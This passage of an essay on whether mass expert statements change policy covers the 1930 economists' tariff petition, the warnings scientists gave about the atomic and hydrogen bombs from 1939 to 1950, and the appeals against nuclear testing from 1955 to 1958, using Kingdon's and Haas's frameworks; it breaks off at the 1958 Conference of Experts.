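# Do mass expert statements on catastrophic technology risk change policy?

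## What counts as a mass expert statement, and how to measure its effect

A mass expert statement is a public text containing a warning or demand that several people sign in their capacity as experts. Most are open letters. *Research communication in the climate crisis* (Graminius, 2023) describes the open letter as an opinion piece or political statement addressed to a particular person or organisation but published to raise awareness of a cause. Open letters date back to the newspapers of the late eighteenth century. Scientists have used them to warn about nuclear war, climate change, gene technology and artificial intelligence. It is much less clear whether governments act differently as a result.

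In *From Scientists to Policymakers*, Gleick gives three reasons why such letters have multiplied: some powerful politicians are openly hostile to scientific findings, scientists see climate change as a threat second only to nuclear war, and social media have made signatures easy to collect. Gleick writes that we cannot know for sure whether the letters move policymakers or just make scientists feel better. That is fair for the letters as a whole, but the effect of a single letter is often easier to assess, because memos, diaries and voting records survive and sometimes show who read what.

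### Assessments, whistleblowers and petitions

An official scientific assessment is an organised review of the evidence that a government or international body commissions to inform policy. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate panel. Officials request an assessment, whereas the signers of a statement offer their views unasked. In spring 2020, more than 2,000 people signed an open letter urging the Swedish government to take stronger action against covid-19. *Evaluation of science advice during the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* classes that letter as informal advice, outside the official channels. The distinction matters when assigning credit for a policy change, because a letter and an assessment often cover the same subject and the letter is easier to remember.

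A lone whistleblower's disclosure has force because the whistleblower has access to information that outsiders lack. A mass statement pools the reputations of its signers and need not reveal anything new.

A public petition is open to anyone and depends on attracting many signatures, which most petitions fail to do. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) reports that the official website accepted 10,950 petitions during the British parliament of 2015–2017. Only 486 reached the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response, and 65 of those reached the 100,000 needed to qualify for debate. The largest, with 4.15 million, called for a second referendum on leaving the European Union, but none was held. An expert statement can work with far fewer names if readers take those names as a sign of knowledge.

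People who sign a mass expert statement are sometimes not experts on its subject, so the number of signatures means little until someone checks who signed. *Misinformation and de-contextualization*, a critique of foreign reporting on Sweden's pandemic, points out that the Swedish letter's six main authors were professors but did not work in public health, and that many master's and doctoral students had signed it. Foreign outlets nonetheless presented the signers as doctors, scientists and professors.

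### What signatures can settle

The pandemic also set off an argument over whether scientists should sign such texts. In autumn 2020, the Great Barrington Declaration called for people at low risk to resume normal life while the vulnerable received "focused protection". The competing John Snow memorandum called for governments to control the spread of the virus until vaccines arrived. Great Barrington drew far more signatures, though that does not show that it was right. Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* (2020) reported that by the end of November the memorandum had more than 6,900 signatures, while Great Barrington had more than 12,000 from medical and public health scientists and another 36,000 from medical practitioners.

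John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, objected to mass expert statements in general. He argued that scientific truth "is not decided by the bulk of signatories" and that almost no scientific knowledge is certain enough to fit into a few paragraphs. He also argued that signers may lack expertise in key parts of the question, and that junior academics may feel pressure to sign what their seniors have signed.

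Deepti Gurdasani, an organiser of the John Snow memorandum, said that people should judge a letter by the quality of its evidence, but she also thought it important to convey a scientific consensus where one exists. Sunetra Gupta, who helped to create the opposing Great Barrington Declaration, defended it as a way for scientists with unpopular views to get a hearing. A letter is a poor way to show consensus, because signers select themselves and nobody knows how many colleagues read the text and declined to sign. A survey of the profession would measure consensus better.

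The usual reply is that petitions can inform debate about ethics and priorities even if they cannot settle facts, and Ioannidis accepts that they have a clear role in ethical and social questions. Bienzeisler (2025) explains in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers* that facts translate smoothly into policy only where people agree on the goal and uncertainty is small. Deciding how much risk of disaster to accept for the knowledge an experiment would produce, for example, is partly a question of values, which more data will not answer. But scientists speak about values as citizens like any others, so their expertise adds least on the questions where petitions are most legitimate. The reply seems strongest for priorities, because people who know a field are well placed to say which of its dangers deserves attention first.

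Ioannidis also worried that political ideology can distort such documents. Bienzeisler's survey of 205 American and 174 German covid researchers is mildly reassuring, because for the great majority, willingness to give advice did not depend on the policies they preferred. However, fewer than one in ten of the researchers in the original pool took part, and the survey covered hypothetical advice rather than signing letters.

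### Attention, regulation and funding

"Effect" can mean at least three things. The first is attention, which researchers measure by counting press articles, legislative hearings, mentions in parliament and answers to opinion polls. Political scientists call the process of gaining this attention agenda-setting, and it can happen without leading to any decision. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) therefore counts an idea as successful in policy adoption only if it beats competing ideas and formally becomes public policy.

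Counting press articles without considering their content can also make a letter look more successful than it was. Graminius's *Open Letters and Climate Communication* (2023) found that most of the European climate letters it studied, some with as many as 20,000 signatures, drew considerable but brief interest. It also found that in some countries the debate shifted from the climate to whether researchers should write such letters.

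Regulation means the rules that a government or other authority adopts. Both their force and their duration matter. A voluntary guideline is far less binding than a statute, and a moratorium (a temporary halt to an activity) may get as much press coverage as a permanent ban but end within a year.

Funding covers money that governments grant or withhold and money that researchers refuse. Refusal is different because signers can do it without persuading any official. A government budget figure is little evidence of a statement's effect unless it is compared with what officials had planned before the statement appeared.

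### Why credit is hard to assign

Scientists tend to write letters when they are already worried, and by then journalists and officials are often worried too. If a law follows, the same concern may have caused it, and the letter may have had no effect. A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident such as an accident that draws attention to a problem, can also prompt both the statement and the law in the same month.

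Any collection of famous expert statements, even one that includes well-known failures, probably overstates how often they work, because it leaves out the letters that nobody remembers. Petition websites log every attempt, so their failures are easy to count. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (2013) found that 94 per cent of the petitions on an earlier British site missed even a modest threshold of signatures. Expert statements have no such register. Graminius had to look for climate letters through search engines and personal referrals, and found 17. A letter that no newspaper printed is unlikely to turn up that way.

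The best-known explanation of why warnings fail to change policy comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists work on, and politics. Occasionally a "policy window" opens briefly and someone can join the three, but many windows close unused. Because attention shifts quickly, the proposal generally has to exist before the window opens.

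On this view, a warning mainly feeds the problem stream. To change policy, it also needs a proposal that officials could adopt, and it needs to arrive when politicians have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon's account also suggests that some letters may appear to have succeeded only because they arrived when other events had opened a policy window. His book concerned how issues reach the agenda, but Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe in *Alive and Kicking at 40* how researchers have since applied the framework to later stages of policymaking.

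The political scientist Peter Haas stresses experts' access to decision-makers, whereas Kingdon stresses timing. Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. They gain influence when decision-makers are uncertain and ask for advice, and they keep it by taking posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats. Haas's own case study was the protection of the ozone layer.

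Signing the same letter does not make people an epistemic community. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but a school such as the Keynesians may qualify because its members also share policy aims. Interest groups don't qualify, because Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, and lobbyists would carry on. Real experts may not always meet that standard either. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) objected that most of the research had covered only groups of scientists and single cases. Single cases make it hard to know what would have happened without the experts.

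### Four tests

What would have happened without the statement is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. Four questions help to estimate it.

1. Did the statement come before the decision? The relevant date is the one on which officials effectively made up their minds, which may be well before the formal vote.
2. Is there a documentary trace, such as a memo, diary or minute showing that a decision-maker used the statement? Private papers are better evidence than speeches. As Haas notes, officials sometimes seek expert advice to justify what they already wish to do.
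3. What else could explain the outcome? Elections, accidents, industry interests and official assessments are the usual candidates.
4. What happened in a comparable case without a statement? The comparison may be another country, another technology or an earlier year.

Haas recommended much the same for epistemic communities: trace their activities, show their influence on decision-makers at particular moments, consider rival explanations, and compare places and periods in which they were active with those in which they were not. A statement that came after a decision cannot have caused it, so failing the first test rules out an effect. A missing trace is only weak evidence against one, because archives stay closed and conversations go unrecorded. The tests also apply where nothing visible changed, since a statement may have prevented something worse.

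### The economists' petition of 1930

A petition about trade is a convenient test case because it is unusually well documented. In 1929 the US Congress took up a bill to raise import duties, known as the Smoot–Hawley tariff. On 5 May 1930 the front page of the New York Times carried a statement by 1,028 economists who opposed it. They argued that higher duties would raise prices, encourage inefficient producers, hurt exports and invite other countries to retaliate (summarised in Irwin 2017, *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932*). *Solons and Scientists*, an editorial in the Harvard Crimson, predicted that the petition would "probably be pigeonholed", like most such protests. President Herbert Hoover signed the bill on 17 June.

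The economists' petition came late, when both chambers had already passed versions of the bill and only the final votes and Hoover's signature remained. The Senate vote narrowed from 53–31 in March to 44–42 in June. Irwin attributes this to Republicans from farm states, who withdrew their support because the final text contained higher industrial duties than the version they had passed. The petition fell between the two votes, so the dates alone could suggest that it caused the change.

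O'Brien notes that Hoover received the petition and privately feared retaliation himself, but as a trace of influence this proves only delivery. Hoover said he signed the bill because it had a "flexible" provision for adjusting duties later and because business needed an end to uncertainty. In the Senate, Reed Smoot had already dismissed a study by three Wisconsin economists on the cost of the sugar duty, saying that economists lacked practical knowledge and that "practical sugar men" had testified to the need for a higher rate. Haas's condition for expert influence, a decision-maker who is uncertain and wants advice, was not met. There was no epistemic community either, since *Economists Against Smoot-Hawley*, which reprints the petition, describes the signers as economists "of diverse stripes".

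Party politics is enough to explain why Hoover signed the tariff bill. A Republican Congress had passed a bill that he, a Republican president, had requested, and it included the flexible provision he had demanded under threat of veto. Irwin thinks a veto would have been almost impossible to justify. If Hoover had vetoed the bill, the petition would probably now be seen as a triumph of expertise. The evidence for that would be thin, because many others also opposed the tariff. A survey found 238 of 324 newspapers against it, the secretary of state reportedly fought it for two days, and the banker Thomas Lamont recalled almost going down on his knees to beg for a veto.

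The closest comparison is the previous Republican tariff, in 1922, which met less vocal opposition and also became law. The match is rough because the Republicans had then recently taken power from a low-tariff party and the economy was still adjusting after the war. Still, nothing in the comparison suggests that the 1930 protest changed the result.

The 1930 petition did win attention, and has kept it. In the Washington Post in 2025, Jeong quoted Paul Douglas, a signer who later became a senator, lamenting that "all our predictions came true". NTU (2018), an American campaign group, invoked the petition in a new open letter against tariffs, and Econbrowser's *Over 1100 Economists, 15 Nobel Laureates and Republican and Democratic CEA Members* gives the size of the response in its title. A later Anti-Tariff Declaration has also drawn more signers than the 1930 petition, according to Economist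 Writing Every Day's *Anti-Tariff Declaration*.

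## Warnings about the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1950

The physicists who first warned the US government about atomic weapons did so privately, in a letter to the president with a single signature, unlike the economists of 1930, who put their warning on the front page of a newspaper. Strictly speaking, the physicists' letter was not a mass expert statement, and the army kept their later wartime warnings secret. These warnings are still worth studying because a small circle of scientists tried almost every way of reaching the government between 1939 and 1950, and the archives show where most of the documents went.

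### The letter to Roosevelt

In late 1938 researchers in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, realised that each split might release enough neutrons to split more atoms, starting a chain reaction that could perhaps power a bomb. Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt on 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that he believed Germany was supporting the research. He urged the United States to support it too.

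According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, more than two months passed before Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, presented the letter to him on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. On 19 October Roosevelt wrote back to Einstein that he had set up a committee to study uranium.

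The committee's first steps were small, though. It recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records a first transfer of $6,000 in February 1940, compared with about $2 billion for the project that eventually built the bomb. The $6,000 supported experiments by Szilard and the physicist Enrico Fermi on a chain-reacting "pile", an early reactor. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

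In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the letter much affected when the bomb was built. He points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission and that something like the committee might have started anyway. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. Wellerstein thinks that if the effort had gone no further, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

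The push came from Britain's MAUD Committee, which the government had set up in spring 1940 to find out whether a nuclear weapon was possible. Its report was therefore an official assessment rather than a letter from outsiders. In July 1941 the committee estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. According to the official history, the report helped the American effort "turn the corner". In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian adds that the chairman of the American committee did not share the report. A British emissary, Mark Oliphant, had to come over and persuade Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of war research, who then took the uranium work away from that committee. In the official history, Bush read a draft within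 days, so the two accounts differ on how smoothly the report got through, though they agree that it was the turning point.

Britain also offers the closest comparison, since its scientists reached the idea of a workable bomb without a letter from Einstein to their head of government. The Nuclear Museum, an American institution, nonetheless calls the letter "vital". The best argument for that view, which Wellerstein concedes, is that the committee kept several scientists working on uranium who might otherwise have moved to other war work. Wellerstein also admits to arguing against the letter's importance more strongly than most historians do. But the letter's fame is poor evidence of its importance, because the government promoted it. After the war, officials put copies in many early printings of the Smyth Report, the public account of the project. Wellerstein reads this as a kind of self-justification,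 meant to suggest that nobody could object to the bomb if even Einstein, a famous pacifist, had thought it necessary.

So the letter did accelerate the technology it warned about, but probably only a little. The fear of a German bomb, which lay behind the letter, had more effect. Scientists on the project wrote in 1945 that this threat had been the main reason for their initiative. The Germans turned out to be little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. Einstein, who signed a manifesto against nuclear war in 1955, said that if he had known this he "would have never lifted a finger".

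Szilard had a more lasting effect on other physicists. In 1939 he persuaded American, British and Danish colleagues not to publish on chain reactions. The immediate effort failed because Frédéric Joliot in France published anyway, but it led to a system for reviewing papers before publication. The US government later made that system part of the secrecy around the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme, and in 1945 the same secrecy kept Szilard's own protest from the public.

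### The Franck Report

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and some of the scientists who had wanted a bomb as protection against Hitler now wanted to stop its use on Japan. Szilard again tried to reach the president through personal contact. That spring he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to show it to President Harry Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

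Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, already had the Interim Committee advising him on the bomb. By 1 June it had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Four physicists served as its Scientific Panel: Fermi, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Compton also directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Szilard worked. When he briefed the staff there on 2 June, seven of them formed a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck.

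Nine days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) finished *The Franck Report*. They wrote as citizens who knew of a danger that others could not know about, and claimed no authority on national or international policy. They argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge. A larger stockpile would not make it safe either, since a rival with fewer bombs might be all the more tempted to strike first. Dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement, so the United States should first demonstrate it "on the desert or a barren island". If an agreement seemed hopeless, they wrote, the country should reveal the bomb as late as possible and use the time to extend its lead.

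Franck and colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. They were right about the arms race but had no influence over the decision they thought would start it.

Franck carried the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the scientists had ignored "the probable net saving of many lives" and that, unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of the next. But he urged Stimson to study the report, according to Burr's collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

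On 16 June the Science Panel (1945) gave the opposite advice. Its four members acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed with one another. But they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation five days later.

Nobody knows whether Stimson read the Franck Report, but his assistant George Harrison sent him a summary of its arguments on 26 June. Many of the Chicago scientists favoured telling Stalin about the bomb before it was used, and this idea gained support in the Interim Committee. The Scientific Panel had recommended much the same thing, so the Chicago scientists can't claim much of the credit.

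Ralph Bard's case suggests that Franck would have failed even if he had got past the aide. Bard had the access Franck lacked, as under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee. On 27 June he asked in writing for a preliminary warning to Japan, but his request changed nothing either.

### The petition and the poll

Szilard then began collecting signatures for a petition to Truman. The first version, dated 3 July, asked him not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, and Szilard then replaced it with a milder version meant to attract more signatures (Szilard, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*). The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the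 moral responsibilities before deciding.

Seventy people in Chicago signed this version, dated 17 July, including an assistant director of the laboratory, several research assistants and a technician. Howard Gest signed a separate text at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, and decades later searched the archive to find out what had happened to it. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted at least 67 signatures from Oak Ridge and about 152 across all versions. None came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Edward Teller had meant to collect some there, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying that scientists had no business exerting that kind of political pressure.

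Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels, and on 19 July he handed the papers to Compton. Compton passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them to General Leslie Groves, the army's head of the project, on 25 July. Groves had disliked Szilard for years and was already looking for evidence to use against him. Groves's office kept the petition for another week before delivering it on 1 August to Stimson's office, where Harrison put it in a secret file. Truman was still in Germany at the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders, and according to Burr's notes he never saw the petition. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

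Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to the president "with the proper comments" because he thought this would help keep the scientists' political activities within official channels. Officials in Stimson's office decided against it. According to a 1946 memorandum by Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, their reasons were that the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had had their say through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country.

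The first of those reasons was accurate. On 25 July, the day Nichols wrote his covering letter, General Thomas Handy signed the order to use the bombs. Faster delivery might have put the petition in front of Truman before then, but it probably would not have changed his mind. Truman later told an aide, Clark Clifford, that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, though this was a recollection that helped justify his decision. Still, Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected the petition to alter events and had mainly wanted the scientists to go on record.

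The signers of Szilard's petition went on record, but the army kept the petition classified until 1958, so it could not win public attention. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later lists in the same file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against signers.

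In the same month Compton had Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists on what to do with the bomb. About two-thirds of the academic staff eligible to take part voted, 150 people in all. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these figures:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
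| Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two rows and told Groves that the scientists generally supported the existing plans. In a later book he put the figure at 61 per cent. In 1960 U.S. News and World Report added the second and third rows and found 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration first. Both sums are correct, but the second option's phrase "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over a bay or an attack on a naval base. The magazine's reading seems closer to what people voted for, because the second option promised Japan another chance to surrender before full use, and the plan Nichols was defending had no such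 step.

### The campaign for civilian control

After the bombing of Hiroshima made the bomb public, people were ready to listen to the scientists. The War Department asked them to stay quiet, and for two months they mostly did. On 3 October 1945 the department released the May–Johnson bill, which many scientists read as a plan for permanent military control of nuclear research. By the end of the month, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

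*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes a movement of young, rank-and-file researchers. Only six of the 23 delegates at the Federation's Washington office that November were 35 or older. The men with government advisory posts, including Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Fermi, stayed out of the movement. For more than a year, its members lobbied officials, spoke to citizens' groups, gave broadcasts and interviews, and wrote for newspapers and magazines.

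They also reused their earlier warnings. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) describes this request as part of the campaign for civilian control. An officer handling it believed that the scientists wanted to prove they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The army agreed to declassify the report but cut several passages with no technical content, including a statement that the way the world first learned of the bomb was a matter of "great, perhaps fateful importance".

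The May–Johnson bill had effectively failed by December 1945. Senator Brien McMahon, an ally of the movement, sponsored a rival bill that gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission. Congress tightened the McMahon bill's secrecy provisions as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and opponents portrayed scientists who objected to the changes as possible spies. Truman signed the bill in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act.

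This is the scientists' best claim to have changed policy in these years. They began campaigning before Congress had decided, and the War Department backed the bill they opposed, so Congress did not simply adopt the executive's first proposal. In Kingdon's terms, Hiroshima had opened a policy window, and McMahon's bill was a proposal ready to go through it. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the lobbying. Drueding counts the act as a victory for the scientists, but the thesis is a study of their movement, and a history of the Senate's role might give more weight to McMahon or to widespread unease about the military running science in peacetime.

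The movement failed to achieve its other main aim, international control of atomic energy. The same speakers and largely the same public supported it, and the United States sent the UN a plan that the scientists liked. But the decision also depended on the Soviet government, over which American public opinion had little influence, and within a few years the negotiations were deadlocked.

### The hydrogen bomb

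The new law gave scientists a formal route to the government through the General Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advised the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member. After the Soviet test of 1949, it considered whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which would draw its energy from fusing light atoms and could be far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. In October the committee advised against a crash programme. Fermi and Isidor Rabi set out their opposition in a separate letter to the commission, which Herken's *A Vested Interest in This Field* dates to 30 October.

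Truman overruled them. At the end of January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

One explanation is that the advisers had access to government but no organised public support. Their advice was secret, and the movement that had beaten the May–Johnson bill could no longer help. Some of its members had lost their security clearances in anti-communist investigations, and Drueding finds that political and financial troubles had essentially shut it down by 1950. This explanation fits well with the different outcome in 1946, when the movement was still active.

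Lack of public backing is not the only possible explanation for the failure of the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and Fermi had no public backing in June 1945 either, and the government followed their recommendation to use the atomic bomb. Officials already favoured that course, whereas in 1949 the two scientists were asking the president to hold back just after the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb. Access to officials seems to have been enough when the advice was to go ahead. The only success in these years for advice to stop was the defeat of the May–Johnson bill, which concerned who would control the bomb rather than whether to build it.

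In February 1950, twelve physicists publicly asked the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. Their statement came days after Truman announced that the country would develop the bomb, so it cannot have influenced that decision, and no president has made the promise they asked for.

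## Scientists' appeals against nuclear testing, 1955–1963

Until 1963 the nuclear powers exploded most of their test weapons above ground, and winds carried the radioactive debris around the world. Scientists began to protest publicly in the mid-1950s. Unlike the physicists who had petitioned Truman in 1945, they were free to publish, and many of their readers were already afraid. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

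The thousands of scientists who had petitioned for an end to testing have a better claim to have influenced policy than the wartime petitioners, but other events explain much of the treaty's timing and most of its terms.

### Bravo and the fallout controversy

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than expected, equal to 15 million tons of TNT or about a thousand Hiroshima bombs. Radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, in waters that were supposed to be safe. The crew developed radiation sickness and one man died. The fallout also reached Marshall Islanders, whom the Americans evacuated only after two days (von Hippel, 2025, *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*).

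The Bravo test is a clear example of a focusing event. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, explain that the arms race had moved quickly and secretly to hydrogen bombs. After the accident, newspapers worldwide wrote about fallout, while officials insisted that it posed little danger to health. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Britain who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, was one of the few people outside government who could check that claim. He calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released, and his findings were widely reported, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

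About half the radioactivity from a large test fell nearby. The rest rose into the stratosphere and came down worldwide over several years. The public worried most about strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 30 years. Researchers in St. Louis tracked it by collecting children's milk teeth. The American chemist Linus Pauling and Andrei Sakharov, who designed hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, worried more about carbon-14, which has a half-life of more than 5,000 years. Each estimated that it would eventually cause millions of cancers and genetic defects.

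Numbers that large come from multiplying a tiny risk to each person by the population of the world over thousands of years. People could therefore agree on the science and still disagree about whether to worry. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the test-ban negotiations, found that the two camps in the American debate of 1961–62 differed little in their scientific analysis of fallout but judged its consequences for mankind differently.

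### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the main author of the best-known appeal of the period. He worked closely with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist who had ignored Szilard's request for secrecy in 1939. Joliot-Curie was a communist and Russell a firm anti-communist, which helped the appeal look independent of both sides in the Cold War.

Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to a packed hall in London on 9 July 1955. It had eleven signers, including Einstein, who had agreed to sign shortly before his death in April. Kraft and Sachse (2020) note in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* that nine of the eleven were Nobel laureates. Rotblat, the most junior signer, became the tenth when he won the peace prize in 1995. Because the manifesto had so few signers, it depended on their fame.

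The Russell–Einstein Manifesto warned that the hydrogen bomb had put the future of the human race "in doubt" and called for a new way of thinking. Kraft and Sachse count an end to nuclear tests among its demands, but its closing resolution was more general, urging governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. In Kingdon's terms, the manifesto contributed to the problem stream but did not give officials a proposal they could adopt.

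The manifesto received press coverage around the world, but there is no good evidence that it changed any government's policy. Soviet and American leaders met in Geneva later that month for the first time since 1945, but their governments had arranged the summit before Russell spoke. Kraft and colleagues attribute the better political climate mainly to the thaw in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death.

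The manifesto's most lasting result was the Pugwash organisation, whose conferences continue today. The manifesto had called for scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger, and Russell planned a meeting in New Delhi for December 1956, but the Suez crisis prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, then paid for a meeting at his summer home in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended in July 1957, four of them from the Soviet Union.

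Participants came by invitation and spoke as individuals. They met privately, then published a statement of their findings. Their stated aims were to influence governments, keep scientists on the two sides in touch, and educate the public. Privacy helped with the first two aims, since a Soviet physicist could say more in private, but it did little to educate the public.

### The Göttingen declaration

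In West Germany the argument was about whether the country's new army should have nuclear weapons. In April 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, as little more than an improvement on artillery. On 12 April eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists replied in a joint declaration. They included Werner Heisenberg; Otto Hahn, who co-discovered fission; and Max Born, who had also signed Russell's manifesto.

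The eighteen signers pointed out that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They argued that a small country would protect itself best by expressly giving up all nuclear weapons. They also promised that none of them would help to make, test or use such weapons, though they supported nuclear power. They could keep this promise without persuading any official, and Russell's manifesto had contained no such commitment.

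The declaration set off a national debate. Adenauer first replied that the scientists were not competent to judge a question of foreign policy, but within a week he met with several of them in his office. The opposition Social Democrats took up the cause.

None of this stopped the government. In September 1957 Adenauer's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won just over half the vote, the best result in their history. In March 1958 their majority in the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons within NATO, which in practice meant German launchers for nuclear warheads that stayed under American control. Large protests followed, but they also failed to change the policy.

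The declaration may have persuaded some people even though Adenauer won the election. The economy was booming and the government had just raised pensions, so many people may have voted for him despite his nuclear policy. But he evidently did not lose enough support over the issue to have to change course.

West Germany never built a bomb of its own, but the timing suggests that the eighteen signers were not the reason. In 1954, before they signed, Adenauer had promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil as a condition of joining NATO. Kraft and colleagues list the country among those for which nuclear armament was not a realistic option. The government never asked the signers to build a bomb, so their promise to refuse was never seriously tested.

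### Pauling's petition

Pauling had also signed Russell's manifesto, but in May 1957 he sent thousands of American scientists a much more specific appeal for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. According to the National Library of Medicine, more than 2,000 had agreed to sign within ten days. Pauling made the appeal public on 3 June and later sent a copy to President Dwight Eisenhower. He then collected signatures abroad, and on 15 January 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition signed by 9,235 scientists. The total eventually reached 11,021. The Arms Control Association mistakenly lists Einstein, who died in 1955, among the early American signers.

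Eisenhower complained about "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence". This criticism was reasonable on arms control, about which most of the signers had no special knowledge. It was less fair on fallout, because the harm depended on genetics and biochemistry, and people in those fields had signed. The remark shows that Eisenhower knew about the appeal, whereas Szilard's 1945 petition did not reach the president. It is evidence that the appeal irritated Eisenhower, but not that it influenced him.

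In 1960 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded the names of those who had helped him collect signatures. Its members suspected that communists had organised the petition. Pauling refused, saying he feared reprisals against his helpers, and the subcommittee let the matter drop. The following year it published a staff analysis of the Pugwash conferences. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) mention this analysis in *Article Review Forum No. 852* when they discuss the accusation that the conferences were a communist front. The senators' interest shows that the scientists had attracted attention, but it also made signing riskier.

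A test ban was on the political agenda well before Pauling wrote his appeal. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, and Adlai Stevenson made it an issue in the 1956 American presidential election. In spring 1957 a Gallup poll found that most Americans favoured stopping tests if other countries did too. The petition may have strengthened this existing support and made it more respectable.

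### The Conference of Experts and the moratorium

In 1957 American and Soviet diplomats both suggested that a test ban could be a first step towards disarmament, but they disagreed about how to check for cheating. Eisenhower wanted scientists from both sides to agree on a monitoring system before any political talks. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first dismissed this as a delaying tactic but gave way in May 1958.

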